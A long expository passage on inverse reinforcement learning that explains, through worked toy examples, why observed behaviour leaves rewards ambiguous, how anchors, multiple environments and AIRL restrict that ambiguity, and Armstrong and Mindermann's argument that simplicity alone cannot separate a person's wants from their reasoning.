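When σ is 1, Ana walks on 98.2 per cent of Saturdays, so the estimated reward for walking is ln 0.982, or −0.02. Tea gets ln 0.018, or −4.02. Coffee gets ln 1, or 0, because she always drinks it once she is in the café. If the café shuts, this estimate predicts that Ana will still walk to it 98 per cent of the time, but under her true reward she would have tea 99 per cent of the time.

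Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching among rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the recorded choices, which is imitation learning. This weakens Ng and Russell's case for inferring rewards, which was that a reward transfers to new situations better than a copied policy does. A reward function can contain no more information than a copied policy, and then it transfers no better. Any advantage must come from something the observer knew or assumed beyond the behaviour, such as that people go to cafés for the coffee.

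### When a deadline helps

In some environments, behaviour does determine the reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out which deterministic environments have this property for softmax agents, and gave efficient algorithms for testing whether a given environment does.

A deadline can help an observer tell the two rewards apart. Suppose Ana has time for only one more action before her bus leaves. She will usually have tea, because the walk alone is worth 0 to her, whereas someone with the shaped reward would usually walk, because the walk alone is worth 9 to them. Later rewards can't affect choices on the last step, so those choices reveal the immediate reward. An observer who knows the deadline, and knows that rewards don't change as it approaches, can work backwards from there.

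A deadline is not always enough to identify an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust summarise Kim and colleagues' condition as requiring the network of states to be "coverable and aperiodic". Roughly, the agent must be able to reach every state, and no number above 1 can divide the lengths of all its possible round trips. For example, someone might go from home to the office one day and back the next, choosing between the bus and a bicycle each time. Every round trip takes an even number of days. Adding 5 to every reward at home adds the same total to every possible fortnight, so this person's choices will never show whether they prefer home to the office. If they could also stay put for a day, some round trips would take one day, and their choices would show which place they prefer.

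Most models in both fields, though, have no deadline, so every day has the same endless future ahead of it. In those models, no amount of data from one environment will remove the ambiguity from potential shaping unless the observer restricts the reward in some way. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same person in sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant.

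### Fixing one reward in each state

The observer is short of one number per state, so economists usually supply one. They choose an action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume that they know its reward. The record then determines all the others. Kang sets out the steps for an anchor reward of 0, and they work in the same way for any known reward. If a₀ is the anchor action, the formula for r(s, a) that led to the log-policy estimate becomes an equation for V alone:

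V(s) = r(s, a₀) − σ × ln π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This equation has exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the choice probabilities give Q for every action, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from Q leaves the reward.

Coffee is the only action in the café, so it has to be the anchor there. On the street, the anchor can be tea. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is 10 for coffee and 5 for tea. The café then has a value of 10, and the street has a value of 5 + 4.02, or 9.02. Walking has a Q of 9.02 − 0.02, or 9, and subtracting 0.9 × 10 leaves the correct reward of 0 for the walk.

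If the observer gives coffee a reward of 0 instead, the café has a value of 0 and the walk gets the whole 9, which is the shaped reward again. The observer has followed the standard procedure correctly but will still send Ana to a locked door.

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. Any softmax behaviour is consistent with any anchor rewards, so the assumption never makes the fit worse, and we can't use the fit to tell whether the assumption is false.

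Some anchors are easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time, where the anchor is the choice to stop reading for good. It seems reasonable to give that choice a reward of 0, since someone who has stopped neither pays for the story nor enjoys it. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can also fix the average reward across several actions in each state, which is useful if, say, a separate survey has measured that average.

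Other anchors are chosen mostly for convenience. Kalouptsidi and colleagues use the example of firms that enter and leave a market. A firm pays a cost to enter and fixed costs while it operates, and receives the scrap value of its equipment when it leaves. Economists cannot work out all three amounts from the firms' choices, and data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare, so they usually set one of the three to zero.

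If researchers set the fixed costs to zero, operating looks more profitable than it is. The model then accounts for why more firms don't enter and stay by overestimating both entry costs and scrap values. It fits the firms' behaviour perfectly. But if the government offers to pay a percentage of the entry cost, the model predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly, because the subsidy applies to an inflated cost and firms recover an inflated scrap value when they leave. Setting the scrap value to zero instead makes entry look less attractive, because the equipment is treated as worthless later. The model then accounts for why firms enter at all by underestimating entry costs, and the estimates can even be negative. Paying 10 per cent of a negative cost makes entry less attractive, so the model can predict the subsidy's effect in the wrong direction.

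### Which ambiguities matter for which uses

Whether this ambiguity is a problem depends on what the reward will be used for. Skalse and colleagues propose checking whether all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. If they do, it doesn't matter which one is true.

Nearly every kind of data that Skalse and colleagues consider is enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Potential shaping is harmless here because it doesn't change the best policy. The behaviour of Bayesian IRL's softmax agent and that of the maximum causal entropy agent leave the reward undetermined in exactly the same ways, even though the two models calculate values differently.

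The main exception is data in which people only rank outcomes and never make mistakes. An observer might know that Ana prefers coffee in the café to tea, and tea to a wasted walk. If the café is open only some of the time, the observer cannot tell from the ranking whether she should go. With her true rewards, the walk is worth 9 times the probability that the café is open, so she should go if that probability is above 56 per cent. Another person with the same ranking might need it to be 90 per cent. Mistakes would also help here, because people mix up two outcomes more often when they are close in value.

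Some kinds of data can rule out potential shaping. In principle, an observer could ask Ana to compare single steps, such as the walk by itself and the tea by itself. She would usually choose the tea under her true reward and the walk under the shaped one. Skalse and colleagues prove that softmax comparisons between pieces of behaviour of every length determine the reward of every possible step. Comparisons between only complete trajectories still allow any shaping that gives all the starting states the same potential. The first result assumes that people can judge a step without thinking about what normally follows it. That may be hard for Ana, who has probably never thought about the walk to the café apart from the coffee.

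Robots can learn from a combination of demonstrations, pushes and off switches. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity about the reward function if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. However, they also find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining them may help little.

The reassuring results also cover only the environment in which the behaviour was observed. Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 in a slightly different form, which uses the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. In that form, walking to the open café has a shaped reward of 9 and walking to a locked door has a shaped reward of 0, so the reward correctly predicts that Ana will have tea when the café is locked. But an inferred reward need not take this form. If the café has always been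 open, nobody has seen Ana walk to a locked door, so a reward of 0 for doing so fits the record no better than 9 or 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a reward may depend on the next state, and the dynamics change for some actions. Then for any list of average rewards for those actions, there is a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly and has those averages in the new environment. This is a worst case, and a sensible algorithm would be unlikely to return 1,000, but that would be due to its built-in bias towards simple answers, since the data would fit 1,000 equally well.

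### Predictions that survive

The shaped reward can still give the right prediction when circumstances change. Suppose the café introduces a charge that lowers the reward for coffee by 5. Under the true reward, coffee falls from 10 to 5, the walk is worth 4.5, and Ana has tea. Under the shaped reward, coffee falls from 0 to −5, the walk is worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and she still has tea.

Suppose the café switches to cheaper beans and the coffee becomes half as good. Under the true reward, the coffee's value again falls to 5, so Ana has tea. Under the shaped reward, the coffee is worth 0, so halving its value changes nothing. The walk is still worth 9, and the observer wrongly predicts that she will go.

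Kalouptsidi and colleagues give conditions for telling such cases apart that an economist can check from the dynamics without knowing the true reward. Earlier work had shown that adding a known amount to a reward is safe, and that changing the dynamics generally is not. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that removing an option is also safe, unless some states disappear with it, and that changing a reward by a percentage is safe only under restrictive conditions. Assuming a simple formula for the reward allows more predictions, including many about more volatile markets, but these are reliable only if the formula is right.

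Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested an anchor on real data. An earlier study of American farmland had estimated how owners decide whether to plant crops, and had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero because there was little guidance on what else to assume. Kalouptsidi's team added farmland sale prices, which are evidence of V, the one quantity that choices don't reveal, and found that the prices were inconsistent with the zero costs. Even so, the old and new models gave exactly the same prediction of how much land farmers would eventually plant if crops became permanently more profitable. Their predictions differed for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause, and for some responses they differed even in direction.

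van der Laan and colleagues prove a similar result for comparing policies. Potential shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies stays the same. An observer can therefore use the log-policy estimate for this purpose, even though it is useless as a description of what Ana likes. It gives −0.02 for always walking and −4.02 for always having tea, a difference of 4, just as 9 and 5 do. The same method can estimate how much people would lose if an online platform withdrew one of its options. It works only if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

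Being able to predict how people will respond to a change is also not always enough to work out how it will affect their welfare, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues show.

One of their negative results concerns other agents. Economists sometimes ask what one group would do with another group's rewards, for example if firms in one market had the entry costs of firms in another. Except in special cases, they cannot work this out from the two groups' behaviour. Suppose Ben goes out on Saturdays too, and his rewards are the same as Ana's except that coffee has a reward of 6. The walk is worth 5.4 to him, only slightly more than tea, so with σ at 1 he walks on 60 per cent of Saturdays. An observer who has fixed the reward for coffee at 0 for both of them will conclude that Ana likes walking more than Ben does. Asked what Ben would do if he liked coffee as much as Ana does, the observer will replace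 his 0 with her 0 and predict no change. In fact, he would walk on 98 per cent of Saturdays, as she does.

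## Using a learned reward in a new environment or body

Suppose Ana chooses each morning between going for a run and reading the newspaper, and reading has a reward of 4. She runs on 98 per cent of mornings, so under softmax choice with a noise scale of 1, a run must be worth about 8. Perhaps she slightly dislikes running (a reward of −1) but likes being fit the next day (a reward of 10), which with a discount factor of 0.9 gives −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Alternatively, perhaps the run itself has a reward of 8 and she doesn't care about fitness. The two explanations differ by potential shaping, so an observer could watch her for years without finding out which is true.

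Observing Ana for a week under different dynamics would show whether she runs to get fit or because she loves running. Suppose she has to take a medicine that cancels the benefits of exercise. If she runs to get fit, a run is now worth −1 and she will run on fewer than 1 per cent of mornings, but if she loves running, she will run as often as before.

A different discount factor would also help. Suppose Ben has the same rewards as Ana but a discount factor of 0.5. If they both run for fitness, a run is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 to Ben, the same as the newspaper, so he will run half the time. If they both love running, he will run as often as she does.

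### How a second environment fixes the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general for softmax agents. The last section's formula for the reward leaves the value function V free. If two agents share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount factors, the formula must give the same reward for both of them, in every state and for every action:

σ ln π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = σ ln π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

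With 100 states and 3 actions, this gives 300 equations for 200 unknown values. If the equations differ enough, they determine both value functions, and therefore the reward, up to a constant.

The two environments count as sufficiently different if adding a constant is the only change to the rewards that is a potential shaping in both. If another change were, the observer could apply it to the reward and still fit both records.

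To illustrate the theorem, Cao and colleagues simulated an agent with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the agent's policy at a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were not the true rewards. When they added the policy of a second agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.25, the algorithm recovered the true rewards up to a constant, with a small numerical error.

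Cao and colleagues did not check their condition in this experiment, and it is hard to check in the form they give. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test that a computer can run. The observer puts the dynamics and discount factors into a matrix and computes its rank, which is the number of independent constraints. With 100 states, the rank must be 199, one less than the number of unknown values.

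Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of environments at random, and all of them passed the test. So did two versions of a 100-square grid, one in which the agent's moves went astray 20 per cent of the time and another in which they went astray 40 per cent of the time.

Changing only the discount factor is less reliable. It works if the agent's actions have enough effect on the next state. If they have no effect, the future doesn't influence the agent's choices, so watching a more patient agent reveals nothing new.

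In practice, an observer may struggle to find two people with the same rewards and known discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest instead watching one person adapt as their environment changes. They think this would suit economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

### Environments that are almost the same

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, but a real observer has a limited number of recordings. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use an example with two states and two actions to show how badly an observer who relies on the test can go wrong. We can picture the example as an office with one desk in the sun and one in the shade. An employee asks for one of the desks each day, and gets a reward of 1 in the sun and 0 in the shade.

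In the first office, the manager ignores the requests and assigns the employee to the shade 75 per cent of the time. In the second, the manager assigns the employee to the shade 25 per cent of the time, but is slightly more likely to leave an employee in the shade if they ask to stay.

This pair of offices passes the rank test. But suppose "slightly" means one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1, an employee who likes the sun will ask to stay in the shade 49.8 per cent of the time, and one who dislikes it just as much will ask 50.2 per cent. At one request a day, an observer would need more than a century to tell them apart. An algorithm could therefore return the true reward with its sign reversed, which would fit both records almost perfectly.

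In a third office, anyone in the shade moves to the sun the next day, and anyone in the sun gets whichever desk they ask for. Someone who likes the sun gives up the sunny desk on 34 per cent of the days they have it. A machine that used the reversed reward to choose for them would give it up on 64 per cent.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use an angle instead of the yes or no answer. They treat every possible reward function as a point in space. The rewards that fit the first record form a flat surface, the rewards that fit the second form another, and the true reward lies where the two cross. A small error in either record moves the crossing point only slightly if the surfaces cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel.

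The angle appears in a bound on regret, which is how much value is lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Suppose an algorithm finds a reward under which both experts have a regret of at most ε. If a machine then uses that reward in any new environment, its regret under the true reward is at most

ε / (C × sin²(θ/2))

where θ is the angle and C is a constant that depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

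The bound covers the worst case and is often too loose to be useful. For softmax agents, C can shrink exponentially as the agent looks further ahead. C also shrinks as the experts make fewer mistakes, so the guarantee is weakest for the most skilful experts.

The pattern held in a simulation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from two experts crossing a grid, each with the wind in a different direction. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then worked better in a third wind direction. It also worked better on a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a different direction than before.

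They also prove a weaker guarantee for an observer who has seen only one environment. If the rewards are limited in size, a reward inferred there will work nearly as well in environments with sufficiently similar dynamics.

### Good predictions from an unidentified reward

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the observer sees. Suppose the weather affects what Ana does, but she cannot affect the weather. Adding 5 to all her rewards on rainy days would not change any of her choices, so her behaviour can never show whether she likes rain for its own sake. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot identify the reward from any number of experts if the environment contains a variable that, like the weather, changes by itself. Many economic models contain one, such as the stock market or customer demand.

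This kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable stays outside the agent's control. Whether Ana likes rain makes no difference to what she will do in a wetter year, but it would matter if she could move to a drier city.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can ignore the remaining ambiguity. All the rewards that fit the existing records lead to the best policy in the new environment if and only if watching an expert there would rule out none of them. The observer can check this without finding such an expert, because the condition depends only on the dynamics and discount factors.

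The test used a grid where the wind could blow in any of four directions. Observing more than four experts, each facing a different mix of winds, added no information. The inferred reward was still visibly different from the true one, but it led to the best policy under a mix of winds that none of the experts had faced.

A model of how firms invest gave a similar result. Firms in the model cannot control productivity shocks, so the reward was not identifiable. Data from two markets with low volatility were still enough to predict behaviour in a market at least 15 times as volatile. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could identify it exactly.

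### Adversarial IRL and the ant

An observer with only one environment can restrict the form of the reward instead. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method that trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier receives single steps, some from the expert's recordings and some from the policy, and estimates the probability that each one came from the expert:

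D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here f is a number that a neural network assigns to the step, and π is the current policy. The policy is then trained to produce steps that the classifier classifies as the expert's. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the policy matches the expert's and the classifier does no better than chance.

At that point, f equals ln π(a|s). This is the log-policy estimate from the last section, which fits any behaviour and can fail as soon as the environment changes. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

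f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first part, g, is the reward term, and the rest is potential shaping. Because g depends only on the state, it cannot give running a higher reward than reading when Ana is choosing between them at home, so the method has to attribute her choice to where each action leads. The shaping term h accounts for the value of what comes later. After training, the observer discards h and keeps g.

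Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are deterministic, and that training reaches its optimum. It also assumes that the environment is what they call decomposable. Cao and colleagues found the original description of this condition imprecise, and too weak on some readings, so they corrected it. In their version, two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in one step from the same state, and chains of links must connect all the states. The last section's commuter doesn't meet this condition, because neither home nor the office leads to both, but would meet it if they could also stay at home for a day.

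The assumption that reward depends only on the state is restrictive, because people also care about effort. If Ana runs for fitness but dislikes running, her dislike is of the action. A reward based only on states has to account for it by making fitness less valuable. Ana would prefer a pill with the same benefits because she wouldn't have to run, but this reward would predict that the pill and the run appeal to her equally.

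The method can still work well when the goal is mostly to reach certain states. Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged ant, then disabled two of its legs. The old gait no longer worked, but the learned reward was good enough to train a new one. GAIL, an imitation method that learns a policy but no usable reward, failed here, though it had performed about as well as their method on tasks where nothing changed. Rewards learned without a separate shaping term also failed in tests of transfer, so the restriction on the reward seems to have made the difference.

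### Choosing which environments to watch

Recording an expert often takes more effort than changing the environment. A robotics lab can easily put a heavier object on the table, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments the observer should choose.

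Their algorithm starts with a warm-up in which the expert demonstrates the task in each available environment, which gives a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, the algorithm picks the environment where a new demonstration should add the most information, measured by how much the expert's best policy would change if some part of the reward were slightly different. If the policy would hardly change, a demonstration contains little evidence about that part.

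Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst regret in any of the available environments. After the warm-up, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An observer who kept cycling through the environments would waste many demonstrations if most of the environments were redundant.

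The proof's main assumptions are that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, that the expert is optimal apart from softmax noise, and that the observer knows the noise scale. If the expert falls short of this noisy optimum, or the observer assumes the wrong noise scale, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall.

For environments outside the available set, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations cannot reduce. It covers parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. For example, if every floor in the lab is dry, demonstrations there won't show how much the expert minds getting wet.

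In one test, the algorithm could choose from 100 small mazes with the same three goals but different walls. With 20 demonstrations, it did as well as an observer who took the mazes in turn and saw 100 demonstrations. However, this result came from a version that skipped the warm-up, so the proof does not cover it. The full algorithm, which used a third of its demonstrations for the warm-up, caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues think their warm-up is longer than necessary.

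The algorithm often picked mazes that were impossible to solve. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random because all the squares within reach are equally good, so the observer can rule out rewards that favour one ordinary square over another.

Villin and colleagues also ran tests on randomly generated environments. When all the available environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing between them made no difference, and copying the expert worked about as well as inferring a reward. Choosing helped most when some environments were much more distinctive than others. After 100 demonstrations from such a set, the worst regret across 1,000 new environments was 0.13 for the version without a warm-up, 0.14 for the full algorithm and 0.20 for taking the environments in turn.

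An observer who inferred a reward from one environment had a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for one who copied the expert's policy from that environment. In this test, Ng and Russell's claim that rewards transfer better than policies was therefore false for an observer who had seen only one environment.

All of these environments had at most 49 states, few enough for the algorithm to solve them exactly. Extending the method to rewards represented by large neural networks is still future work.

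### Estimating both environments together

Sometimes the observer already knows where the reward will be used. For example, a car company might record expert drivers on a test track and want a policy for city streets, where it has plenty of data on how traffic moves but no expert recordings. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the track recordings and then use it to find the best policy for the city, but any error in the estimated reward carries over to the second step.

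*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) solves the two problems together. Each environment has its own Bellman equation, which a correct value function must satisfy exactly. The method is called minimax because it searches for the value functions that come closest to satisfying both equations, while using a second set of functions to find where they fail worst. It adjusts the estimates for the track and the city at the same time, so it can correct errors on the track according to how much they would matter in the city.

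With unlimited data, the two approaches give the same answer. With limited data, the estimate for the track will not satisfy its equation exactly. In the two-step approach, this error affects the values for the city in direct proportion to its size. Hao and colleagues prove that the joint approach removes this proportional effect, so a small error for the track has only a much smaller effect on the values for the city. The joint approach cannot remove errors caused by too little data on how either environment behaves.

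The joint method also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues fix the reward with an anchor, as economists do, and assume that the anchor is right and that the reward is the same in both environments. A false anchor would therefore cause errors in both approaches.

They compared the approaches on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. Recordings of experts were scarce (2,500 simulated patients), while data from the new environment were plentiful (25,000). In this test, the joint approach was much better at predicting how well a policy would do, reducing the mean squared error in the estimated values of the patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7. It was hardly any better at choosing a treatment policy, as the regret of the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

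### A different body

Russell's original definition counts the agent's body as part of its environment, so disabling two of the ant's legs is a change of dynamics. The theorems above can cover such a change if the set of states and actions stays the same. The ant's actions do stay the same, because it can still send commands to all four legs.

A robot that learns from videos of people shares no such list with them. A gripper cannot copy the movements of five fingers, so a reward for finger movements would not apply to it. The reward can carry over only if the outcome can be described in the same way for both bodies, such as by whether the plates are clean and in the rack.

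XIRL, a method that Kevin Zakka and colleagues published in 2021, learns such a description from videos of different bodies doing the same task. It trains a neural network to assign similar codes to images from the same stage of the task, whichever body appears in them. The robot's reward then increases as the code for its current camera image gets closer to the code for a finished task.

This reward leaves the robot free to find its own way of moving, but it is only useful if the robot can reach the same outcome. It also leaves out anything the images don't show, such as how tiring the work was. If nobody in the videos breaks a glass, the videos contain little evidence of how bad that would be. This gap matters more for a robot than for a person, because a clumsy gripper may break glasses that human hands would not.

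### The reward has to stay the same

All of these guarantees assume that the agent in the new setting has the same reward function as the expert, although the dynamics, the discount factor and the body can differ. When the evidence comes from two experts, they must also share that reward function.

An observer who assumes that two people share a reward can sometimes detect that the assumption is false. In a problem with many states and actions, two people with different rewards will usually behave in ways that no single reward can explain. But this check can fail. Suppose Ana, with a discount factor of 0.9, runs only to get fit, while Ben, with a discount factor of 0.5, loves running and doesn't care about fitness. Both run on 98 per cent of mornings. The only shared reward that fits is 8 for running and 0 for fitness, so the observer will conclude that Ana loves running too. If she starts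 taking a medicine that cancels the benefits of exercise, the observer will predict that she keeps running, but she will almost certainly stay at home.

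## Why flawed reasoning hides what a person wants

Most afternoons, Ana takes a handful of the office peanuts and goes back to work. When she is on the phone, she finishes the bowl and then complains of a stomach ache. Most people would conclude that she likes peanuts in moderation and overeats when distracted. An observer who assumes softmax choice would struggle to reach this conclusion, because the softmax model treats mistakes as random and Ana makes the same one on every call. To that observer, she seems to want the whole bowl when she is on the phone.

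Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough to infer both how Ana reasons and what she wants, even if the observer always prefers the simplest explanation.

### Splitting a person into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes everything about how the person thinks, such as forgetfulness, bias and short-sightedness. An observer can see only the person's policy, p(R). The methods in earlier sections all fix the planner in advance, and even then potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous.

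To give the observer every advantage, the observer is assumed to have perfect knowledge of the environment and of Ana's policy, and so to know what she would do in any situation. A pair made up of a planner p and a reward R is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Two compatible pairs make the same predictions, so no further observation can favour one over the other. Watching someone in a second environment can settle the reward when the planner is known, but it doesn't help here because the policy already includes what Ana would do there.

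Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Given any policy π and reward function R, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. Ana's behaviour is therefore compatible with a love of peanuts, a hatred of peanuts, or a wish to see the office flooded.

That planner is contrived, but the observer needs a reason to reject it. In Bayesian terms, the probability of Ana's behaviour under a given reward function is a sum over planners:

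P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The observer cannot compute this without P(p), the probability they assign to each planner before seeing any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be the case purely from what is the case.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Caution is of limited help to a machine that cannot identify someone's reward. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret will be at least half of the maximum under some possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to inferring preferences.

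For example, suppose the machine has to choose between peanuts and an apple for Ana, and the reward for each is between −1 and 1. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it gives her a snack worth −1 instead of one worth 1. A machine that always gives her peanuts could be making that mistake every day. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other policy can guarantee a lower expected regret.

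Let M be the maximum regret, and suppose it occurs when the reward function is R, the best policy is A and the machine follows B. Then V(A) − V(B) = M, where V is a policy's value under R. Suppose the machine instead follows any policy π. If the true reward function is R, its regret is at least V(A) − V(π). If the true reward function is −R, every value changes sign, so its regret is at least V(π) − V(B). These two bounds add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

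This worst case doesn't show how likely the harmful reward function is. Nobody who had met Ana would give equal odds to R and −R. The observer needs a principled way to rank the compatible pairs, and the usual candidate is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. In the reviews that NIPS published in 2018, one referee pointed out that the regret theorem was not new and recommended more emphasis on the paper's result about simplicity.

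### Three odd explanations of Ana

The result rests on three pairs that fit any policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate.

In the greedy pair, the reward is 1 for whatever Ana does in each situation and 0 for everything else. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. On this account, Ana likes peanuts and always chooses well, so even her mistakes, such as finishing the bowl while she is on the phone, count as things she wanted.

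The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs. The reward is −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Under this pair, Ana hates peanuts and eats them because she always does what she hates.

In the indifferent pair, the reward is 0 for everything, and the planner outputs Ana's policy for any reward function. This pair describes Ana as eating peanuts from habit and wanting nothing.

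All three pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, but they have very different consequences for a machine meant to help her. Under the greedy pair, it should bring her a full bowl whenever the phone rings. Under the anti-greedy pair, it should stop her from doing whatever she is about to do. Under the indifferent pair, nothing it does matters to her. Most people would want it to leave the peanuts on the table but move them out of reach during calls.

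### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million nines have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity.

Start with the shortest program for any compatible pair. Add an instruction to run the planner on the reward function, and the result is a program for Ana's policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, they are to set the reward to 0 and have the planner output the policy regardless. For the greedy pair, they are to give 1 to whatever the policy does, give 0 to everything else, and pick the highest. If c is the length of all the added instructions, then

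K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any compatible pair) + c

where K is the complexity. This is true even when the compatible pair is the simplest one of all, so the degenerate pairs are always within c of the minimum.

A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, since the two minus signs cancel. The pair (−p, −R) is also about as simple as (p, R), even if (p, R) is the explanation most people would accept. Under (−p, −R), Ana dislikes a handful of peanuts, enjoys stomach aches, and reliably chooses what she dislikes, except when a phone call distracts her and she accidentally does something she enjoys.

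The last step is to show that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. They point out that a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A sensible planner has to account for the exact size of this effect, and for why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair doesn't have to include any of this, because under it nobody ever makes a mistake.

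They also argue that behaviour leaves many judgements about rationality open. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour, without success.

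### Where the argument is only partly formal

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Ana is the single character 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by considering only "reasonable" languages, in which the added instructions are short. They rely on intuition to judge how short the instructions must be, and defining a reasonable language is itself an open problem.

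The size of c matters because the standard way of turning Occam's razor into probabilities halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. Even if c is only 20 bits, the simplest pair could be about a million times as probable as a degenerate one. The NIPS referee raised a related problem with an earlier draft and asked for an upper limit on the constant, but expected the central claim to hold anyway.

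The word "reasonable" is also informal when applied to a pair, and means that the pair agrees with human judgements about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann could not define it precisely, because a precise definition would probably solve the whole problem by letting a computer search for the pair that fits it best.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A penalty for slow programs doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex rules out both pairs, but an observer could get around this by using the greedy pair for some situations and the indifferent pair for the rest.

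### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that everything proved so far is consistent with the sensible pair being the simplest. The shortest way to write down Ana's behaviour might be to write down what she wants and how she thinks, and then combine them. Each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus some extra instructions, so it would be slightly longer. An observer who applied the razor strictly would choose the sensible pair. The arguments about bias and culture show that this pair is complex, but not that anything simpler generates the same behaviour.

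Kokotajlo also thought the argument proved too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions. They could instead start from an empty universe and add a "law" that lists everything that happens. By the same reasoning, this degenerate theory would be nearly as simple as the best one, yet few physicists would conclude that Occam's razor is useless.

Armstrong replied with a comparison to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture of Ana's behaviour, and another unpacks into the same picture plus a detailed picture of her biases. The second file must be larger unless some simple rule can produce the picture of her biases from the picture of her behaviour. Nobody has found such a rule. Kokotajlo answered that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if the shortest program for Ana's behaviour already keeps her wants separate from her reasoning,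 adding the picture of her biases makes the program barely longer.

Kokotajlo seems to be right about the logic. The dispute then depends on a factual question, whether the shortest description of human behaviour has a separate part for wants. Kokotajlo doubted that it does. He expected a mature science of the brain to describe many interacting parts, leaving people to argue about which ones a machine should serve and which it should correct. He therefore objected to the argument but suspected that its conclusion was true.

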